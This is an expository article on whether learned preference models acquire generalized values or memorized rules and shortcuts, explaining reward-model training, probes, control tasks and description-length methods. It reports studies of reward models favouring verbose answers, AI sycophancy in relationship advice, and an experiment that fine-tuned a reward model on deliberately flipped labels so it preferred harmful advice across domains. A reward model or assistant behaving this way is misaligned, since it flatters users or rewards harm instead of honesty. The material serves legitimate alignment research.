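# Telling memorized rules from generalized values in learned preference models

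## What a preference model learns, and three things it might have learned

A preference model is a language model trained on judgments about which of two responses is better. The judgments come from paid annotators, users or other AI systems, and each compares two answers to a single question. Developers want the model to favour honest or helpful text on any subject, including those the judgments don't cover. It is hard to tell from the model's verdicts alone whether it learned to do this, because a model can match the training judgments perfectly by learning the intended value, learning some simpler feature that correlates with it, or memorizing the cases.

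Researchers in natural language processing developed two methods, control tasks and minimum description length (MDL), for a closely related problem. Both examine a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have applied both together to a preference model, so much of what follows describes how to do so and what related evidence suggests.

### From comparisons to a score

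The most common preference model is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers start from a pretrained language model. Such a model converts a text, layer by layer, into vectors of internal activations, and any such vector is a representation of the text. A reward model uses the vector from the top layer at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), because that position comes after the whole prompt and response. Where the original model had machinery for predicting the next word, developers attach a linear head, a list of weights w with one weight for each entry of the vector. The score is the weighted sum:

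r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the response and h the representation. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls h the "preference representation" after training. The method also works at large scale. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear head on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a chat model with 72 billion parameters.

Nobody supplies target scores. The training data consist of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one of them marked as preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability:

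P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The training loss, which Lambert (2025) derives from this formula in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. The loss is 0.13 when the annotator's choice leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training lowers the average loss by adjusting the head and, usually, the network beneath it. According to Lambert, most developers make only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. *Nemotron-Cascade* tried longer schedules and also found one pass best.

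*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to all the scores for a given prompt doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between scores. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects. The loss also reflects which answer the annotator chose, but not why. The score gap equals w · (h(A) − h(B)), so any property of the text that shifts the representation along w and coincides with the annotator's choices will lower the loss. That property could be honesty, length, or a phrase that happens to be common in the winning answers.

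Reward models do not write anything. The language model that does the writing, after fine-tuning, is the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. It maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(policy, reference)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate reward model and fits the policy to the preference pairs directly. It uses the same Bradley-Terry loss, but with an implicit reward in place of r:

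β · log [ policy probability of y given x / reference probability of y given x ]

Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model, so the question of what a preference model has learned also applies to policies. However, Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, note that a reward model's score is computed from the last position only, while DPO's implicit reward adds up contributions from every token of the response. A policy therefore has no single vector that one can inspect to find its reward. Other policies are trained only on demonstrations, which are answers to imitate, with no rejected responses.

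### An honesty example

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on 1,000 preference pairs, half about medicine and half about coding. In each pair, the annotators favoured an honest answer, such as one admitting that a drug trial was small or that code will fail on large files, over one that bluffs. After training, the reward model ranks all 1,000 pairs correctly. The developer then tests it on relationship advice. A user describes a quarrel and asks whether their partner was in the wrong. One response points out that it can't tell from only one side of the story, and the other warmly agrees with the user.

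The reward model might have memorized cases, so that it gets a judgment right only because that pair, or a near copy, was in its training data. It might have learned a shortcut, a simple feature that correlates with preference in the training data but is not the reason for it. For example, honest answers about medicine and code may well be longer because caveats add words, and a rule that scores longer answers higher would then be very accurate on them. Or it might have learned a generalized value, a single internal feature or rule that gives the right judgment across unfamiliar domains, even where shortcuts give the wrong one.

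All of these can reach the same training accuracy, and they need not be pure to do it. Say the honest answer is the longer one in 900 of the 1,000 pairs. A length rule gets 90% right, and a model that also stores the 100 exceptions gets everything right. Say instead that the annotators mislabelled 30 pairs by accident. A real honesty rule then agrees with 97% of the labels, and it too reaches 100% if the model stores the 30 mistakes. The candidates come apart only on other pairs:

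| Test pair | Memorized cases | Length shortcut | Generalized honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the training data | right | right | right |
| New, medical, honest answer longer | near chance | right | right |
| Relationships, honest answer longer | near chance | right | right |
| Relationships, honest answer shorter | near chance | wrong | right |

"Near chance" is a simplification. A reward model inherits many tendencies from its pretrained base, and a model that had only memorized its training pairs would fall back on those tendencies when given unfamiliar ones. A fair test therefore compares the reward model with the base it started from.

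The table also shows why "memorized or generalized?" is too coarse a question. A length rule generalizes too, since it carries over to new medical pairs and to relationship advice. A developer who checks only held-out accuracy won't notice the problem until someone supplies short honest answers. This is a realistic worry. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and other automated evaluators in its experiments favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) found that reward models relied too heavily on simple features such as length when they scored unseen pairs.

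Relationship advice is a demanding test because honesty and agreeableness can conflict there. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of conversations with the company's Claude models, used an automatic classifier to detect sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or praise. The classifier found it in 9% of guidance conversations overall and in 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained newer models on synthetic relationship scenarios, and sycophancy fell in every guidance domain. This is consistent with a value spreading from one domain to others, but much else changed between the model generations, and Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the drop.

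Puri and Prakash ran a controlled experiment similar to the honesty example, but with harmful advice instead of dishonest advice. They fine-tuned Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model, on 1,000 medical pairs in which they had marked the harmful answer as preferred. They matched the two answers in each pair for length and hedging, and used a different language model to write the test pairs, so that the generator's stylistic quirks could not explain the result. Before fine-tuning, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in none of the 799 test pairs. Afterwards, it did so in 99% of new medical pairs, 86% of career pairs and 55% of relationship pairs.

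The 55% is a large rise from the starting point of zero, even though it is close to chance. A control model that learned to favour polite medical answers reached only 2% on relationships, while fine-tuning on financial advice brought that figure to 90%. Memorized cases cannot explain these results, since the test pairs were new and mostly about other subjects, and the matching makes a length shortcut unlikely. But the model may not apply one general rule about harm. On test pairs with open-ended questions, such as what to do as ruler of the world, the medically tuned model scored the harmful answer higher only 17% of the time. The original reward model had also learned from 26 million curated pairs, so the 1,000 new ones may have reversed a distinction that it already made. A model that learns honesty from medicine and coding alone could therefore behave differently.

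### Why the labels leave the reason open

Even a single pair of responses can be ambiguous. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a user asks what mitochondria do. One response is correct and short, the other is wrong and long-winded, and the reward model scores them 1.23 and −0.92. The gap could reflect correctness, brevity or both.

The most obvious difference between two responses may not be the reason an annotator preferred one. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) discusses a pair from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, in which the prompt is a nonsense complaint about having "a flurk in my glooben". Both responses ask for clarification, but the preferred one is longer and names the two unfamiliar words. The annotator objected to the tone of the rejected response, writing that it came across as "a little snarky" and dismissive for asking the user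 to rephrase in English. Without that explanation, a reader might infer that the annotator valued detail. The paper concludes that preference annotations underdetermine principles, because one choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons, and it proposes collecting the reasons along with the choices. People do not always report their own motives accurately, but a written reason rules out some interpretations. The standard Bradley-Terry loss does not use this information.

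A large dataset narrows down the possible reasons for a preference only if it includes pairs in which those reasons favor different answers. If the honest answer is always the longer one, ten thousand pairs are no better than a hundred for telling a preference for honesty from a preference for length. Adding a few dozen pairs in which the honest answer is shorter would begin to distinguish them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls it "reward confusion" when limited data cannot distinguish the true reward function from incorrect alternatives.

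Eisenstein and colleagues showed how much reward models trained on the same labels can differ in practice. For each of several tasks, they trained 25 reward models on the same data, using five pretraining runs that differed only in their random seed and five fine-tuning runs on each. On held-out summarization pairs, the largest of these models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 candidate responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Near-ties among the candidates could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, because models from other pretraining runs gave the picks significantly lower scores than the model that had made them.

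### Short rules, long lists

One way to distinguish a rule from a collection of cases, when both fit the data, is by the length of their descriptions. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses the example of addition, where a network does better to learn the rule than to store every possible sum. The same holds for preference labels. Without a rule, sending the labels of 1,000 pairs to someone who already has the texts takes 1,000 bits, one for each pair. With a rule that fits every pair, the sender transmits only the rule, and the message gets no longer as more pairs arrive. If the rule fails on 50 of the 1,000 pairs, listing those exceptions adds fewer than 300 bits. Codelength, the quantity behind the MDL method, makes this kind of count precise.

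A short description of a model's preferences is evidence that the model did not just memorize a list of cases, but it does not show whether the model learned a value such as honesty or some other rule. "Choose the longer answer", for example, is probably shorter than any workable account of honesty.

A model can also learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. English speakers turn "jump" into "jumped" by rule and remember "went" as an exception. Farné and colleagues built a mathematical model of learning in which a fraction of the labels follow a rule and the rest are random facts, and asked when one network can both recover the rule and recall the facts. In the simple learners they could solve exactly, the two goals often conflicted. Regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small, could improve the rule but worsen recall. In experiments with images, the representations of deeper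 networks reduced this trade-off considerably. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found something similar inside language models trained on partly wrong labels. The components that produced correct general answers appeared to be a subset of those that reproduced the memorized errors, which suggests that memorization built on the general mechanism. Verhoeven and colleagues add that memorizing can sometimes help a model generalize. In the honesty example, then, proof that the reward model had stored the 30 mislabelled pairs would not show whether it had also learned a sound honesty rule.

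### Looking inside with a probe

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's representations. The researcher freezes the model, runs texts through it, collects the vectors and trains only the classifier. Huo and colleagues did this with reward models, using labels for six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. In the honesty example, the researcher would train a probe to tell honest from dishonest answers on medical and coding texts, then test it on relationship advice. If the probe still works there, and also works on short honest answers, the representations probably contain something common to all three domains.

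A probe's failure to generalize is harder to interpret. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model, to distinguish true from false statements of five kinds, from definitions to ethics. A probe trained on one kind worked on the others. But on sycophantic lying, where the model abandons its own answer to match the user's, the same probes scored only about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophancy, did well on all of them. They conclude that general and narrow truth features coexist in the same model, and that a probe trained on one domain can pick up a mixture of them. A reward model's honesty could be a similar mixture, and relationship advice brings out sycophancy in particular.

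A probe's success is also hard to interpret, because the probe is itself a trained model. With enough parameters and few enough examples, it can memorize which vector goes with which label, and its accuracy then reflects its own capacity more than what the reward model learned. Two ways to correct for this are codelength and selectivity, which compares the probe's accuracy on real labels with its accuracy on random ones.

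## Control tasks and what a probe can memorize

A probe may have high accuracy because the model's vectors represent the property in a form that is easy to read, or because the probe had enough capacity and data to learn to compute the property from other information in the vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the probe could learn on its own.

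The main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe receives the vector for one word in a sentence and predicts the word's grammatical category. Most English words nearly always take the same tag, so a probe that can identify the word from its vector can score highly by memorizing a tag for each word, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "company". This would work even if the language model represented only the identity of each word and nothing else about grammar.

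### Building the control

A control task is one that a probe can solve only by storing such a dictionary. To build it, the researcher lists the distinct words in the corpus, called word types, and draws one of the 45 tags at random for each. Common tags get a proportionally higher chance, so that the mix of labels stays about the same. Suppose "company" draws the tag for adverbs. Every occurrence of "company" then carries the adverb label, in the training and test sentences alike and whatever the context. The researcher trains a probe of the same design on the same vectors with these new labels, measures its accuracy on held-out sentences, and subtracts:

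selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them correctly only by identifying the word and recalling its label. Even a probe that has memorized every training label scores below 100% accuracy, because it can only guess the labels of words that never appeared in training.

Because the random label belongs to the word type, a probe can memorize it in training and use it on new sentences. If each occurrence had its own random label, every probe would score at chance on new sentences, however much it could memorize. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a control like this, permuting the training labels but not the test labels. Its stated purpose is to check that held-out performance depends on the match between labels and vectors, not on label balance or the fitting procedure.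 The check is sensible, but it does not measure how much a probe could gain by memorizing.

Control tasks also work for tasks without a fixed set of labels. In dependency edge prediction, the probe picks out the word that each word grammatically depends on, so the number of possible answers varies with sentence length. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word, or to the last word.

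### What the control showed on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 built from recurrent networks. These are their results for its first layer, in percent, with 1,000 units in each hidden layer:

| Probe | Task | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | Part of speech | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Part of speech | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
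| Two hidden layers | Part of speech | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Bilinear | Dependency edges | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | Dependency edges | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | Dependency edges | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On real part-of-speech tags, the linear probe and the probe with one hidden layer are almost equally accurate. But the probe with a hidden layer also learned an arbitrary dictionary to 92.8% accuracy, so its 97.3% on the real tags is weak evidence about how ELMo organizes grammar. The linear probe could also memorize a good deal. Low selectivity shows that a probe could have achieved much of its accuracy on the real task by memorizing, not that it did.

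Several limits on the probe raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut control accuracy on part of speech from 92.8% to 80.6%, while real accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 raised its selectivity to 33.0. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped most on dependency edges, where it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2. Training on fewer sentences worked for part of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary facts, but it reduced accuracy too much on dependency edges.

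Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not reliably help. At a dropout rate of 0.4, the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4 on part of speech. Stopping training early made little difference on that task, though it helped the nonlinear probes on dependency edges. Researchers normally use these techniques to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. A memorized dictionary creates almost no gap because the same words appear in the test sentences, so good held-out accuracy does not rule out this kind of memorization.

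The control also changed a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, at 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0, because accuracy on the random tags was 6.0 points lower there. Hewitt and Liang offer the alternative hypothesis that the first layer's small lead comes from the probe relying on word identity, which may be easier to read from the layer closer to the input. The second layer may therefore represent grammar at least as well, but selectivity alone can't settle which layer is better.

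### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" is a false one. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the labels T and the representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a label T before seeing the representation R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can't compute H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss on new examples, in bits, is an upper bound on it, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, and deliberately making it smaller only makes the estimate worse.

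Their second step uses the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. For any function c,

I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Processing a sentence can destroy information about its grammar but cannot create any. A language model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot hold more of this information than the sentence does. If different sentences always produce different vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues consider a mild assumption, the vectors hold exactly as much. In that case, we can tell whether the information is present without training a probe.

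The argument also applies to preference models. Training cannot make a reward model's vectors contain more information about honesty than the prompt and response already do. A probe that could judge honesty from the raw text could also judge it from the reward model's vectors, or from those of its pretrained base, provided the vectors preserve the text. Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure of what preference training taught the model.

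Pimentel and colleagues also object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it the same random tag everywhere, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. The ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorizing. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalize memorization, since learning a language includes memorizing its words.

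They propose control functions instead, which leave the labels as they are and degrade the representation. One such function replaces the vector for a word in context with a fastText vector, which is the same for that word in every sentence. The gain is the information that the context adds:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

They estimated this gain for BERT, a widely studied language model, in eleven languages. BERT provided more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of them, and in English the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For the relations between words, where context should matter more, BERT provided more information in all eleven, but the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

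In Turkish, the estimated gain on part of speech was −0.13 bits. The data-processing inequality rules out a negative true gain, and Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to finite training data, which kept the probe from recovering from BERT's vectors everything that fastText supplied directly. Their explanation also provides the best reply to their objection, which is that information can be present in a representation and still be too hard for a real probe to extract. They concede that Hewitt and Liang's work could be read as being about how easily information can be extracted, and they call on the field to define "ease of extraction" properly, which codelength attempts to do.

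Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the original distinction with the same mathematics. They write a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

where KL is the divergence of the probe's predictions from the best ones that the representation allows. H(T) does not depend on the probe or the representation. A low loss can therefore come from an informative representation, or from a probe that has learned the task well, as Hewitt and Liang had said.

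Zhu and Rudzicz compare selectivity, measured by loss instead of accuracy, with the gain from a control function. With perfectly random controls, the errors of the two criteria differ only by terms that depend on the randomization and the mix of labels. But this derivation covers an idealized case in which control labels are independent of the representation. Labels assigned by word type are not independent of it, because the word can be identified from its vector, and fastText vectors are not random either.

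Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support a weaker connection between selectivity and gain. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French. They describe this as strong agreement because the accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated just as weakly with each other, at between 0.06 and 0.18. With correlations this small, two researchers using different criteria could still choose quite different probes. Zhu and Rudzicz's advice to judge a probe against some control rather than by its raw performance does not depend on the two criteria being interchangeable.

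### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found an exception. They replaced the usual classifier with a prompt. The language model GPT-2 receives a trained sequence of vectors, called a prefix, followed by a sentence and the word to be labeled, and outputs the label. GPT-2's own weights stay frozen.

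Running the method on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights shows how much the prefix can learn by itself. Prompting scored 13.1% on part of speech with this network, barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. A linear probe scored 38.8% on the same network, and a probe with hidden layers scored 47.9%. By this test, prompting was the most selective of the three methods.

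The control task reversed the ranking. With a random tag for each distinct word and the pretrained GPT-2, the accuracies were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the random network. Accuracy fell for all three methods, and prompting dropped to 7.7%. Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. The earlier ELMo results suggested this too, since the same linear probe memorized better from one layer than from the other.

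One possible explanation, which Li and colleagues also raise, is that a prefix steers the network's computations from inside. A pretrained network has useful computations to steer, including ones that recognize words, while a random network produces noise. If so, failure on the random network is weak evidence about what the prefix can memorize in a pretrained one. It seems safest to treat selectivity as a property of a probe and a representation together, and to vary only one of them in any comparison.

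In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at 19 points during the training of two Pythia language models. Selectivity was negative at every point for two grammatical properties, a word's depth in the sentence's structure and its distance from the word it depends on. These properties depend more on context than on the word, and word identity was easy to read, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so the trend was informative even though the level was not.

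Wang and colleagues kept the training and test sequences separate in their tasks on word-sequence statistics, so memorizing the training sequences could not help a probe on the test set. The control score, a measure of fit that can go below zero, was negative throughout. Because selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control score, it was higher than the real probe's score. Selectivity should therefore be reported with both scores.

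### Choosing what to randomize

Word identity is the natural thing to control for in tagging, but in other tasks a probe can exploit other things, and recent studies have built their controls around those. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, give a careful example from November 2026. They studied two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They took the hidden state at each step of a written chain of reasoning and patched it into a run in which the model had to answer directly, without reasoning first. If the answer was right, they labelled the state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the state and tested each probe only on questions outside its training set.

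Averaged over 25 tasks, the probes had an AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a random state that recovers the answer above a random state that fails to, so guessing would score 0.5. But early states in a chain recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the chain a state is.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The origin control assigns one random label to all states at the same position, much as Hewitt and Liang gave one label to every occurrence of a word. A probe can predict these labels only by recovering the position. The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at the same position. This preserves each position's true success rate, and the best a probe can do is learn those rates.

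| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Within-position control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The origin scores show that a linear probe can partly read position from the states and attach arbitrary labels to it. But the within-position scores show that the actual success rates by position contribute only a little to the real probes' performance, so position cannot account for most of what those probes found.

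Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but one case shows that selectivity alone can be misleading. On a causal judgement task, Qwen's probe scored 0.524, barely better than guessing. Its within-position selectivity was 0.042 only because the control scored slightly below 0.5, and its selectivity against the origin control was −0.021.

Neither control rules out a confound at the level of the question. Some questions may be easy, so that most states in their chains recover the answer. If a hidden state encodes whether its question is easy, a probe could predict the label without distinguishing recovering states from failed ones in the same chain. Both controls break the link between labels and particular questions, so this ability would count towards selectivity. Testing for the confound would require shuffling labels within each question's chain, which preserves the question's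 success rate.

A control rules out only the confound it was designed for, so the main design decision is which patterns in the labels to preserve and which to remove. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes on models that track a changing state through a sequence, such as the nesting of brackets. Its control gives each sequence the full series of labels from another sequence, which preserves any pattern tied to position but removes the link to the sequence's content. Control accuracy stayed at the level that position alone would give. On the bracket task, this was about 24%, compared with 100% for the real probes.

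*Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, assigns one random answer letter to each question. If each question appears only once and the test questions are new, a probe can't use what it memorized, so its accuracy on this control will be near chance whatever its capacity. Grouped labels reveal memorization only when the same groups recur in the test data.

An alternative to control tasks is to test a probe on words that were not in its training set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does this when probing for the number of times a character occurs in a word, arguing that control tasks don't suit its setting. The probe therefore can't succeed by memorizing each word's count. But splitting the data by word does not by itself rule out a cruder rule that also works on new words. For instance, longer words tend to contain more of any given letter, so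 a probe could estimate the count from word length.

Random labels cannot expose a rule like that, because randomizing the labels also removes their correlation with length. The researcher has to measure directly how well the suspected feature predicts the real labels. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which probes whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question, includes a baseline that uses only the elapsed time. When the visible part of the video kept growing, that baseline scored 0.63 to 0.74, and 0.956 on one set of clips. With a fixed-length window on an evenly spaced schedule, it fell to about 0.5, which is chance.

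A probe that looks for benchmark questions in a model's training data learns to separate suspect questions from questions the model has not seen, and it will use any difference between the two sets, including their topics and dates. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) therefore requires both a control with random labels and the strongest classifier that one can build from surface differences alone.

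Subtracting a baseline adds uncertainty, because the baseline is itself an estimate. When Braun repeated one correction with different random splits of the data, the correction varied more than the chance fluctuations in the test itself, and including that variation raised the paper's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Selectivity is also a difference between two estimates, and a single random labelling may happen to be easy or hard. *Refit the Probe* averages over ten permutations partly for this reason.

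Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, recommend that every probing study report a control-task baseline. They also write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property, but this claim is too strong when a probe can use shortcuts. In the honesty example, a probe that reads only answer length could have high selectivity, because it could score well on the real labels and near chance on random ones.

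## Description length and how simply a label can be read

Selectivity subtracts a control score from the probe's accuracy, whereas description length includes the difficulty of learning in the score itself. A probe that predicts well after a few examples, or with a few simple weights, scores better than one that needs a large dataset or complicated weights to do equally well. This is one way to measure the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues wanted the field to define precisely.

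The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of a dataset is the one that yields the shortest description of it. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace the principle to a 1978 paper by the statistician Jorma Rissanen. Voita and Titov (2020) applied it to probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

### A sender, a receiver and the missing labels

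Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a model's vectors x₁, …, xₙ for n texts, but only the sender has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, such as whether each text is honest. The sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the two share nothing else, the sender can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible label values. For 1,000 labels that are either "honest" or "dishonest", that is 1,000 bits.

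If both already had a trained probe, the sender could do better. A standard result in information theory is that a label with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to encode, so the whole message takes

L = − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of text i. A label with probability 0.9 costs 0.15 bits, one with probability 0.5 costs a full bit, and one with probability 0.1 costs 3.3 bits. This sum is also the cross-entropy loss that researchers usually train probes to minimize.

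But the receiver does not have the probe, which the sender trained on the labels that the receiver lacks. A probe that had memorized all 1,000 labels would bring the sum close to zero, because its weights would contain the answers. A fair count therefore has to include the bits needed to communicate the probe. Voita and Titov use two codes, which account for these bits in different ways.

### Charging for the probe's weights

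In a two-part code, the sender first transmits the probe's weights, θ, and then uses the probe to encode the labels:

L = L(θ) − Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights, and on a precision δ to which they round each weight. Sending the m weights θ of a probe then takes L(θ) = −log₂(α(θ) · δᵐ) bits.

Sending every weight of a neural network at the same fine precision is wasteful, because the exact values of many weights hardly matter. The variational code replaces the single setting θ with a distribution β over weights, which is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest. The sender draws θ from β at random and transmits it for −log₂(α(θ) · δᵐ) bits. Once the receiver has the labels and can work out β, the receiver can also recover the random bits that the sender used for the draw. These are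 worth −log₂(β(θ) · δᵐ) bits and could have carried another message, so they count as a refund. Subtracting the refund cancels the precision and leaves log₂(β(θ) / α(θ)), which averages out to the KL divergence between β and α. The full codelength is

L_var = KL(β, α) − E_β [ Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

where E_β is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the cost of the probe, and the second is the cost of whatever the probe still gets wrong or is unsure about. Training searches for the β that makes the total smallest.

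For example, suppose the prior for one weight is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the weight makes no difference to the labels, β can equal the prior and the weight adds no bits to the description length. If the weight has to be near 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds 3.3 bits, and with a standard deviation of 0.01 it adds 6.6. A rule that depends on many exact weights therefore has a long description.

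These description lengths depend on the prior. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that one model can have a short description under one code and a very long one under another, and that the two-part approach does not determine which code to use. Voita and Titov chose priors that favor switching off whole neurons during training, so their method also shows how large a probe each task needs.

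### Charging for the examples

The online code, also called the prequential code, avoids sending weights at all. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's design, its random seed and its training procedure, and divide the labels into S blocks that end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n. The sender transmits the first block with the uniform code. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses it to encode the second block. They retrain on the first two blocks, encode the third, and so on. Because they run the same procedure on the same data, they always have identical probes. The total is

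L_online = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their vectors)

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ stands for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. The sender pays for each label before the probe trains on it, so memorizing a label saves nothing unless it helps to predict later ones.

This invented example has 1,000 binary labels in four blocks. The label is easy to read from the vectors in one case and hard in the other.

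| Block | Labels | Easy: bits per label | Easy: total | Hard: bits per label | Hard: total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.1 | 60 | 0.8 | 480 |
| All | 1,000 | | 240 | | 855 |

A code length of 0.1 bits means the probe gave the correct label a probability of 0.93, while 0.8 bits means a probability of only 0.57. The probe has learned most of the rule after 200 labels in the easy case, but is only a little better than guessing after 400 in the hard case.

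Despite this difference, the two probes could have the same accuracy on the training data. Suppose that after training on all 1,000 labels, each probe fits them at 0.05 bits per label, or 50 bits in total. Subtracting this from the online codelength leaves 190 bits in the easy case and 805 in the hard one. Voita and Titov interpret the remainder as the codelength of the model, because it is how many more bits the labels take to encode for someone who doesn't know the final weights than for someone who does.

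Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this remainder the regret and work out when the interpretation holds. They prove that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided that the trained model gives the training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew only the inputs and the final weights would. This condition fails when a model underfits, and also when it memorizes so strongly that the weights almost uniquely identify the labels. The split into "model" and "data" is therefore least reliable for a probe that has memorized its labels, although the total codelength is valid either way. In their experiments with 540 image classifiers, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. On another dataset, three badly underfitted networks had negative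 regret, which cannot be a description length.

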